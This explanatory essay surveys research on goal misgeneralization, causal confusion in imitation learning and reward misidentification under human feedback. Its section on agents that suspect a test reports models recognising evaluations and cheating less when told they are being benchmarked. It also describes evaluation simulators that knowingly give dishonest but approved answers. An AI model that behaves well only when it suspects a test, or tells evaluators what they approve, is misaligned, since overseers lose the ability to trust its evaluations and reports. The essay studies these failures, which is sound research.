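All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent has instead learned a proxy with an unknown relation to recovery, its past behaviour puts no limit on its preferences in the new environment. If the observer can assume that the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, whatever the treatment and blood pressure, the lower bound on the agent's preference for B is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the goal is known and −1 when nothing is known about it. Agents can learn such proxies because, as Friedl and colleagues prove, training that leaves the goal ambiguous may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

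An experimenter who can design new environments can learn more about an agent's goal than a passive observer can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that such experiments can in principle identify the goal. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and according to the paper, language models probably do not meet them.

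### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike the maze agents, a capable recent language model may recognize that it is being tested, because a case that distinguishes between possible goals is unusual by design. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will then act the same as one that always behaves well, and the experimenter cannot tell how either would behave in ordinary use.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, adds that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

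Considering that it might be being tested may not change what a model does, but there is some evidence that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

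Anthropic looked for the same effect inside Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools on transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of them, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

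## Can reward alone settle which goal is learned?

Suppose a learner uses Bayes' rule to work out what produces its reward. It considers two hypotheses, that the coin produces the reward and that the end of the level does, and it starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the end. Suppose also that the game is a little unreliable. When the agent does the thing that earns the reward, the reward arrives 80% of the time, and when it does anything else, a stray reward arrives 20% of the time. After each level the learner updates its odds:

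new odds = old odds × P(observation | end) / P(observation | coin).

In an ordinary training level, the agent reaches the coin and the end together. Both hypotheses give the reward a probability of 0.8, so when a reward arrives, the learner multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.8, which is 1. When no reward arrives, it multiplies them by 0.2/0.2, also 1. After a million such levels the odds are still 4 to 1. The learner can estimate very precisely how often a reward comes at the end of a level, but it has no evidence about whether the coin or the end produces it.

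Now suppose someone moves the coin to the middle of the level. The agent touches it and receives a reward, which had a probability of 0.8 if the coin produces the reward and 0.2 if the end does. The odds favoring the end over the coin fall from 4:1 to 1:1. A second level like this brings them to 1:4 and a third to 1:16, so the learner is 94% sure that the coin produces the reward. An agent that ran past the coin and got nothing at the bare end would learn just as much, because that result has the same probabilities under the two hypotheses.

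The starting odds represent the learner's inductive bias. A network trained on reward does not calculate odds, and training can strengthen its initial bias. In the idealized learner that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the more probable of two equally rewarded policies becomes even more probable relative to the other.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A similar problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer the reward it is maximizing. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of this ambiguity, two of which matter little. The first is that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because all behaviour is optimal when every state is worth the same. The second is that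 changing the reward's unit or zero point does not affect behaviour. An agent for which four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 acts exactly like one for which they are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The remaining cause is that the observer has seen too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

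Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can recover the reward function to any desired precision, apart from its units. The experimenter first has the agent choose between two states at a time until the choices identify the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches from one choice to the other determines the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With a single maze on a 10-by-10 grid, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

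This result is about an observer rather than training, but a similar problem arises in training. If a reward function fits the optimal behaviour in every training maze, an agent could pursue it and still earn the full reward the designer offers. A new kind of maze can rule out some of these functions, but another of the same kind can't.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues state this as a theorem about training. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with chance variables for facts about the world, decision variables for what the agent does, and utility variables for what the designer rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. They treat a change in the agent's circumstances as an intervention on the chance variables. For a program that answers questions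 about weather reports, a shift to hotter weather is one such intervention.

They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. CoinRun is ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level as long as the coin is at the end of every level, at least if the agent can take the same routes to both.

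Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's policy is optimal for the training reward in every training situation but, in some new situations, is optimal for a different goal and very poor by the standard of the training reward. Few real networks would meet this definition. It is stricter than the one in Shah and colleagues' paper, which requires only competence.

Under the lemma that follows, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if two conditions hold. First, the training environment is ambiguous between the training reward and a goal that diverges badly from it in other environments. Second, the training method may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal in training.

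The proof uses an agent that pursues the end of the level perfectly in every situation and correctly understands how the world works. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for reaching the coin, so it is one of the agents that training may produce. It fails once the coin moves. Much of the conclusion is contained in the assumption that training does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well, so the lemma is only as strong as that assumption.

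Agents can also fail when the reward is unambiguous. Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese around the corner of the maze, so that the two goals no longer had the same optimal policies. The lemma therefore did not apply, but the agents still used the corner as a guide.

### An evaluator that can be wrong

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma for the problem of getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They define an honest answer as the one the system's own model of the world rates as most probable. Developers usually can't inspect that model, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges to be correct. Training could therefore produce an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would approve. The result depends on whether the evaluator makes mistakes during training or only afterwards.

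Suppose first that the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that in some cases the agent can tell that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. For example, a code reviewer might usually overlook errors that appear only in leap years, passing 90 out of 100 programs with such an error. An agent that honestly calls all 100 incorrect agrees with the reviewer 10 times, while one that calls them all correct agrees 90 times. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent whose behaviour is optimal under such training is an evaluation simulator. This holds whether or not training is indifferent, because the honest agent receives less reward.

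If the reviewer instead makes random slips, clicking the wrong button on an unpredictable 10% of programs, an honest and accurate agent agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time, and no other strategy does better.

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder questions later. Honest and approved answers then coincide throughout training, so the environment is ambiguous between them. If training also doesn't favor one agent over another that does equally well, it may produce either the evaluation simulator or the honest agent. The theorem doesn't give the probability of either outcome.

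The guaranteed failure is reward misspecification, since the dishonest answer scores highly on the training reward. The possible failure is goal misgeneralization, which needs a different remedy. In CoinRun, a designer can give the agent evidence for the intended goal by adding levels with the coin elsewhere. For an agent that answers questions, the cases that separate the truth from the evaluator's verdict are those where the evaluator is wrong and so rewards the wrong answer. Adding harder questions without improving the evaluator would therefore replace a possible failure with a guaranteed one, provided that the agent can learn the pattern in the evaluator's mistakes.

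### What a robust agent must know about causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the claim that an agent that copes with a wide range of new situations understands what causes what. Such an agent should know that the coin produces the reward, so one might hope that this problem disappears as agents become more capable.

They consider an agent that makes a decision, knows which change has been made to its environment, and cannot retrain. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value or shifting an object's position. If the agent has low regret under all of these changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. When the regret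 is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion to it, and they vanish when the agent is optimal.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take an invented case with the barometer, in which an agent must bet on whether there will be a storm, without seeing the weather. It gets 1 point for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one. An experimenter tells it that, with probability q, she will force the air pressure low and let the weather take its course, and that otherwise she will prevent any storm. If p is the chance of a storm when the pressure is forced low, the overall chance is q × p. An optimal agent bets on a storm when this is above one half, so it switches at

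q = 1 / (2p).

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the test, forcing the barometer's needle low instead of the pressure. The agent switches at q = 0.8, which means a storm chance of 62.5%. When she forces the needle high, the agent switches at 0.8 again. The agent's bets therefore show that moving the needle has no effect on storms. With enough such tests, the experimenter can recover the whole causal graph, including variables that the agent never observes directly.

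The experimenter could do this only because she knew how much the agent valued a correct bet. Suppose it valued a correct bet on a storm only two thirds as much as a correct bet on calm. If the true chance of a storm with the pressure forced low were 80%, the agent would switch at q = 0.75. An experimenter who assumed it valued both bets equally would mistake its unusual goal for a false belief that the chance was 67%.

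Richens and Everitt's proof likewise assumes that the utility function is known. They also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility function defined on the same variables. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun could use it to reach the coin, the end of the level or the nearest enemy. The model doesn't determine which of these is the intended goal.

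The theorem also has limited implications for real agents. It applies only to agents that perform well under a very large set of interventions, and it excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the part of the world that determines its reward, which rules out most games. It doesn't imply that ordinary reward training will produce an agent that performs this well. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine.

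### Extensions to other agents

Later work relaxed several of these conditions. According to Friedl and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the theorem in 2025 to tasks where the agent's decision does affect its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that face new goals instead of new environments. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices between pairs of incompatible goals, they recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

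√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. It recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

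An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. If two features always change together, the agent can plan just as well without knowing which one affects the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone intervenes on one of them.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance on average rather than on every goal, and allows agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. In its tests, the agent commits in advance to one of two outcomes, for instance that an action will lead to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. If the agent sees all of its surroundings, its choices across different values of k reveal the probability it acts on. These choices show what follows from an intervention, but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent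 had acted differently.

Nayebi also remarks that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between things its tasks never test. This applies to confounded training. An agent that has only encountered the coin at the end of the level has not needed to represent the coin and the end as separate causes of reward, and high performance in those levels is no evidence that it does.

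### A mistaken belief or a different goal

An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to get the reward and mistakenly believe that reaching the end of the level produces it. Or it might know that the coin produces the reward and pursue the end of the level anyway.

The Bayesian learner at the start of this section has a mistaken belief, if it acts to obtain reward. So does a football referee described by Friedl and colleagues, who wants to make correct offside calls but wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate reports and makes the wrong call. The evaluation simulator, by contrast, may know the right answer and give another. The imaginary agent in the proof of the lemma has no false beliefs, so goal misgeneralization is possible without any error of causal inference.

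A single choice can't separate the two explanations, as the example of the bets shows. Richens and colleagues describe the underlying relationship. A model of the world and a goal together determine what an agent should do. From the agent's policy and its model, an observer may be able to infer its goal, and from its policy and its goal, an observer can infer its model. The policy alone leaves both open. Several kinds of further evidence would help, if the agent can take in new information:

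| Test | Mistaken belief about the reward | Different goal, correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to predict which target will earn the points | Predicts the end | Predicts the coin |
| Give it the task of advising another player who wants points | Sends the player to the end | Sends the player to the coin |
| Show it repeatedly that the end earns nothing | Switches to the coin | Keeps going to the end |

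These tests assume that the agent answers sincerely and takes the advising task seriously. If a language model had a goal of its own and suspected a test, it might go to the coin until the test ended. An agent might also fail to switch because it is bad at learning from new evidence. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with coloured spheres, the agent kept following its unreliable partner even though its input included the penalties. This is evidence against a mistaken belief that the agent could correct, but it doesn't show that following had become a goal.

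If an agent accepts instructions, an experimenter could go further by assigning it a range of known goals, reconstructing its beliefs from how it pursues them, and then using those beliefs to interpret what it does without instructions. Richens and colleagues note that their method recovers an agent's model, even where the model is wrong, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. The experiment depends on the agent actually pursuing the goals it receives.

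The distinction between a mistaken belief and a different goal may not be a real one for the CoinRun network. The network can't answer questions or take in new information without retraining. Its critic makes something like a false prediction about the wall, but the actor chooses the moves, so correcting the critic after training would not change what the agent does. It may be more accurate to say that the network learned a way of moving.

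### Is real training indifferent?

The obvious objection to the impossibility result is that real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that earn the same reward, and there is good evidence for this. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses influenced the agents' later preferences more than any other feature and black influenced them least, although the reward favoured neither shape nor colour.

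Brown and Young could predict these preferences from the agents' training. Their model assigns a value to each colour and shape and simulates how training changes those values. In the simplest case, training on one object raises the value of every other object according to how similar the two are, which Brown and Young estimated from the agents' choices. In the larger version of their study, they used one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents. After fitting the model only to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the preferences of agents with two. These results come from one type of network in small mazes, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that training selects at random among equally successful agents.

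But a bias helps the designer only if it favours the intended goal. A designer who wanted an agent to seek out black objects, and trained it on black crosses, would probably get an agent that preferred crosses. In the Bayesian example, the bias sets the starting odds. If these are 4 to 1 in favour of the coin, the intended goal, they will still be 4 to 1 after a million confounded levels. The reward in those levels teaches the learner to play well but doesn't change which goal it favours.

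Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference already covers part of the objection. Training counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem therefore still applies when training has a bias that nobody understands, but it would not apply if developers understood the bias well enough to rule out the wrong agent. A bias that makes the right agent very likely but not certain is also consistent with the theorem, and might be good enough in practice.

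According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. This claim is broader than the theorem, which also requires the strategy to be indifferent. The theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that a method that rewards only behaviour could still favour honest agents because of the network it trains or the data it started from.

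Prior knowledge is the most promising source of such a bias for language models. A model trained on text about coins and games would start out favouring the intended goal in CoinRun. But its training text presumably also contains a good deal of information about which mistakes human evaluators make, and this makes it easier to learn to simulate the evaluators. So for questions that people can't check, it is unclear whether prior knowledge favours the intended goal or simulating the evaluators.

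Feedback on a model's internal states would challenge the theorem more directly. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may give identical answers in training but differ internally, because only the honest agent reports what it believes. If developers could read those beliefs, they could reward answers that match them, and the two agents would no longer receive the same reward. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of such feedback, but only for future work. The tool that reads the beliefs would itself be an evaluator, and if it made learnable mistakes, training could favour an agent whose internal states scored well on the tool over an honest one.

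## When does acting on the world reveal the cause of the reward?

A person can find out whether a barometer's needle causes storms by moving the needle, but not by only watching it. A reinforcement learner acts on its world at every step of training, so it might seem able to work out what causes its reward.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) divides causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining. A driver who asks what will happen if she brakes hard is asking about doing. If she later asks whether braking hard prevented an accident, she has to imagine what would have happened had she not braked hard. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that an agent learning from its own actions can answer questions about doing without a causal theory, because the frequencies it observes are causal effects.

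The reward comes after the action, so it can't have caused the action. A correlation between them can then mislead the learner only if something it can't see affects both. But an agent chooses its actions on the basis of what it observes, so it has access to everything that influenced the choice. If the situation s includes all of those influences, then

P(reward | s, do(a)) = P(reward | s, a).

Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with an ice hockey player; the numbers here are invented. The player is injured in half of her games. She scores on 40% of her shots when healthy and 10% when injured, and she shoots at 80% of her chances when healthy and 20% when injured. A coach who doesn't know about the injuries sees 34% of her shots go in. If he ordered her to shoot at every chance, 25% would go in. The player knows when she is injured, so she can learn both true scoring rates from her own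 experience.

The coach's problem arises because he is learning from the actions of someone who knew more than he did. It disappears if the learner can see everything the other agent saw. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began by training on games between masters, and it could see the whole board, just as they could.

### What an action identifies

The agent in CoinRun can learn the effect of running to the right as reliably as the hockey player learns the effect of shooting. But running to the right takes it to the coin and to the end of the level together. Let c be 1 if a run reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and let e be the same for the end of the level. The chance that a course of action a earns the reward is

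P(reward | do(a)) = Σ P(c, e | do(a)) × P(reward | c, e),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of c and e. In the training levels every run reaches both or neither, so the agent sees only two of the four. It learns that reaching both earns 10 points and reaching neither earns nothing. A game that pays for the coin, one that pays for the end, and one that pays only for reaching both would all produce these results. The agent could measure the effect of every action perfectly and still not know which game it was playing.

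This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's result, which concerns only the effects of actions the agent can take, since the agent can't move the coin.

Deng and colleagues give the more practical example of a system that learns from users' clicks which articles to recommend. The system chooses what to show, so it can measure how each recommendation affects clicks. If the articles people click on during training always have sensational headlines as well as interesting content, the system may learn to recommend sensational headlines. Showing an interesting article with a dull headline could reveal the mistake, but only if such an article is available.

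### Better policies, narrower data

Training may discourage an agent from taking an informative action even when one is available. Suppose a detour of 20 steps would let an agent test whether the coin or the end of the level earns the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving 20 steps later makes the reward worth about 18% less, so training makes the detour rarer. If training reduces the detour rate from 20% of levels to 0.1%, the agent makes 100 tests per 100,000 levels instead of 20,000.

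This can end in what *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) calls a steady state, in which an agent does what it thinks best and the results fit its beliefs, so it has no reason to revise them. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the tribe expects. Skipping the ritual once would show that the belief is false, but the tribe sees that as a terrible risk. The paper models an agent with explicit beliefs, which a game-playing network may not have, but the network can still stop producing the data that would correct it.

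Rituals of this kind may also arise from chance rewards. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons access to food for 5 seconds in every 15, whatever they were doing. Nearly every bird developed a fixed routine, as Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that some turned anticlockwise, tossed their heads or hopped from side to side. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner argued that conditioning presumably depends only on the order of a response and a reward and how close together they occur. Whatever a bird was doing when food arrived became more frequent, and so more likely to coincide with the next delivery. A pigeon could find that turning made no difference by comparing how often food came with and without it, but a bird that turned nearly all the time would have little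 experience of what happened when it didn't.

Skinner took the variety of the routines as evidence that they had arisen by accident. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) contrast this account with the stimulus-substitution hypothesis, which they credit to Staddon and Simmelhag. It holds that animals come to treat signals of food much as they treat food itself, which would explain the routines without accidental reward. The history article *Making Animals Alcoholic* describes another problem for Skinner's account, raised by John Falk. His animals drank heavily when fed on a schedule, but they drank just after each pellet, and accidental reward should strengthen behavior that comes just before the food.

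Skinner's pigeon experiment is therefore doubtful evidence that chance rewards create false causal beliefs. His feedback loop could still occur in an algorithm that strengthens whatever action preceded a reward. An algorithm that compares each reward with the average is less prone to this, because when every action has the same expected reward, an action can look better than the others only by chance.

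### Learning from someone else's actions

An imitation learner doesn't need a reward. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from the expert's observations. The network acts only after training, so it lacks the advantage that Schulte and Poupart describe.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's images are the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

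The rule "brake if the light is on" can look very good in training. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200 frames of video, and the light shows what the driver did in the previous frame. The rule is then wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, which makes it 99% accurate. On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian steps out, so the network doesn't brake, which keeps the light off.

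The extra information made the imitator worse by giving it an easier way to predict the driver's braking. The network learned P(brake | light), the probability that the driver brakes when the light is on, but it needed P(brake | do(light)), the probability that the driver brakes when someone switches the light on by hand. The driver would ignore a light switched on that way.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the imitator's input also included the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. But those given the previous action either needed many more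 demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading clue to their experiments on purpose, so they also cite a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, by Wang and colleagues, in which nobody had added one. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion, an explanation that Wang and colleagues had not offered.

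### Repairing the imitator

In MountainCar, a standard test fails to identify the true causes from the recordings alone. The test measures whether a feature still helps predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. Each of the two real causes adds less than 0.02 bits of information, while the misleading clue adds 0.027. The previous moment almost completely determines the present one, so even a real cause looks redundant.

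De Haan and colleagues therefore let the imitator act. They train a single network with a switch for each feature that determines whether the network can use it, and they set the switches at random during training. Then they choose a setting of the switches, run the resulting policy in the game and record its total reward. Thirty features allow about a billion settings, too many to try, so they fit a simple linear model to the runs so far to estimate how much each switch helps, and use it to guide the choice of the next setting.

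In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs brought the imitator close to the performance of one that had never seen the misleading clue, and the final settings let the true causes through and blocked the clue. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each picture to 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. The method fully repaired the damage from the misleading clue in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro.

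The researchers also tried asking the expert what to do in the situations where different settings disagreed most. This took few questions in MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, an older method that also consults the expert, needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games, probably because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. Trial runs and expert questions both also need features that can be switched off separately. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions.

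Trial runs help because the imitator's mistakes break the correlation. When the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is in the road while the brake light stays off, which lasts only an instant with a good driver. The low reward that follows is evidence against the brake-light rule. But no mistake the CoinRun agent can make would move the coin.

Later researchers found other ways to separate the features. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state, which requires neither rewards nor querying the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a true cause. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct the imitator's attention to the same parts of the picture. For self-driving cars, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*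 (2025) describes a simpler remedy from earlier work, which hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

It is less clear how much copying explains the failures of newer imitators. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measured how strongly these policies' actions depend on their earlier actions, relative to the demonstrations. An imitator that copied itself too much would score above 1, but the diffusion policies scored well below 1 on three simulated tasks. Diffusion policies also often get worse when given a longer history. According to *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), nobody has yet rigorously established how much of this decline is due to causal confusion.

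### Learning to experiment

An agent could avoid these problems by testing what causes what before it commits itself. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* that a network can learn to do this from reward alone. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a large family of tasks that each require it to find something out. Training adjusts the network's weights, and the network learns to use its memory to work out each new task.

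Dasgupta and colleagues gave an agent tasks that each had five variables connected by a different causal graph. One variable was always hidden so that it could act as an unseen confounder. The agent first had four steps in which to set visible variables to 5 and observe the others. Then the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Choosing at random would get −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 would get about 0. To do better, the agent had to work out how this change would affect the other variables. For the test, the researchers fixed the agent's weights and used 408 graphs unlike any in its training.

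The comparison agent couldn't set variables but could ask to see cases in which a variable happened to be 5. Such cases are only observations, so a hidden confounder could still mislead it. Overall, the agent that could intervene did only slightly better (p = 0.06), but its advantage was clear in the tasks where a hidden confounder affected the variable at −5. It also did better than an agent that intervened on variables at random, so it had learned which experiments to run.

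Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could learn to experiment purely by imitation. Their tasks also had five variables, A to E. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted during training.

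In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network did the experiments itself, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of any of four simpler rules. Two of these rules used only correlations, and another repeated whichever intervention had given the goal variable its highest value.

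The network's success depended on experimenting and on having seen a variety of graphs. Networks that could only watch the variables change on their own did much worse, and those that went straight to the goal did worse still. The main experiment used 1,277 training graphs. With 428, the network handled the new link less well, and with 195 it did poorly. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

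Imitation works here because the recordings contain the expert's interventions and their results, and the expert has no information that the network lacks. The network also learns a procedure for finding causes and applies it in each new task, whereas the brake-light network learned a fixed association that it had no way to check.

In both sets of experiments, however, the agent knew what it was being asked to maximise and only had to discover how the variables affected each other. Another task from Lampinen and colleagues is closer to the CoinRun problem. An object earns a reward if it is the only one of its colour, shape or texture, and the agent doesn't know which of the three counts. The agent has a wand that changes one feature of an object at a time. With the help of explanations during training, it learned to use the wand to find out which feature earned the reward.

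### When acting is enough

The wand lets the agent separate the features that might be earning the reward, which the CoinRun agent can't do. If CoinRun had a lever that moved the coin away from the end of the level, an agent could pull it, go to the coin, and learn in one attempt whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end. It couldn't learn this from a million ordinary levels, because the coin is always at the end.

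But the agent would need a reason to pull the lever. Suppose that it loses 1 point by pulling it, and that it treats the coin and the end of the level as equally likely to be what earns the 10 points. If the two are in different places in a later level, an agent that hasn't tested has an even chance of going to the wrong one and missing the 10 points, an expected loss of 5. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a level is above 20%. In ordinary CoinRun training that chance is zero, so the agent would learn from its rewards to leave the lever alone. Dasgupta and colleagues' agents had a reason to experiment because every task ended with a question they could reliably answer only by experimenting. A designer can also reward an agent directly for visiting unfamiliar situations, and children often test how a new toy works without being rewarded for it.

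The incentive can also be too weak. That seems to be why the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese was scattered around it.

The agent must also be able to use what it finds. During training, an algorithm can adjust the policy after each result. Once training stops, only an agent with some form of memory can apply a result to its next decision. Dasgupta and colleagues' network had such a memory and had practised using it, and a language model can keep results in its context, the text it is working from. The networks that play CoinRun have no memory. If the lever appeared only after training, they could pull it and see where the reward came from, but they couldn't use that result in their next decision.

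## What do language models learn when the reward is human approval?

Nobody can write a program that detects a good answer to an arbitrary question the way CoinRun's code detects contact with the coin. Developers of language models therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and they train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model's score for an answer is the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, can reward a proxy in two ways. The reward model may assign higher scores for a feature that merely accompanies good answers, or the people may approve of something other than a good answer.

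### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Brown and Young used the same formula for their maze agents' choices. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose people care only about quality, but the better answer in every pair is one point higher in quality and 100 words longer. Let the score be a × quality + b × length, with length in hundreds of words. If people choose the better answer 88% of the time, its score must be 2 higher, so the choices require only that a + b = 2. A score with a = 2 and b = 0, which matches what people care about, fits the choices no better than one with a = 0 and b = 2, which ignores quality.

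Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches one of these solutions. If it starts with both weights at zero, it raises them equally and stops at a = b = 1, so length gets half the credit. If the network's input signal for length is three times as strong as its signal for quality, length gets nine tenths of the credit.

The error appears when length and quality no longer rise together. If an answer is one point worse than its rival but 300 words longer, then with a = b = 1 its reward is 2 higher. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time, but they would actually choose it only 12% of the time. More comparisons of the original kind would not correct this. But if people also compared equally good answers of different lengths and split evenly between them, only b = 0 would fit the data.

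### Accurate predictions, bad rewards

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one task, Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. A program produced the preferences from a known true reward, so the researchers could train one robot on the reward model's scores and another on the true reward. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

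| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on its scores | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reacher** | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| **Feeding** | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| **Itch scratching** | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the bad behaviour higher scores than the good behaviour, so the robots' training was not at fault. The Reacher arm learned to spin very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the comparisons. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model gave higher scores for a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. That distance is negative behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Training on the scores had taken the robots into situations that the comparisons didn't cover, where the reward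 models' high accuracy on new comparisons didn't guarantee correct scores.

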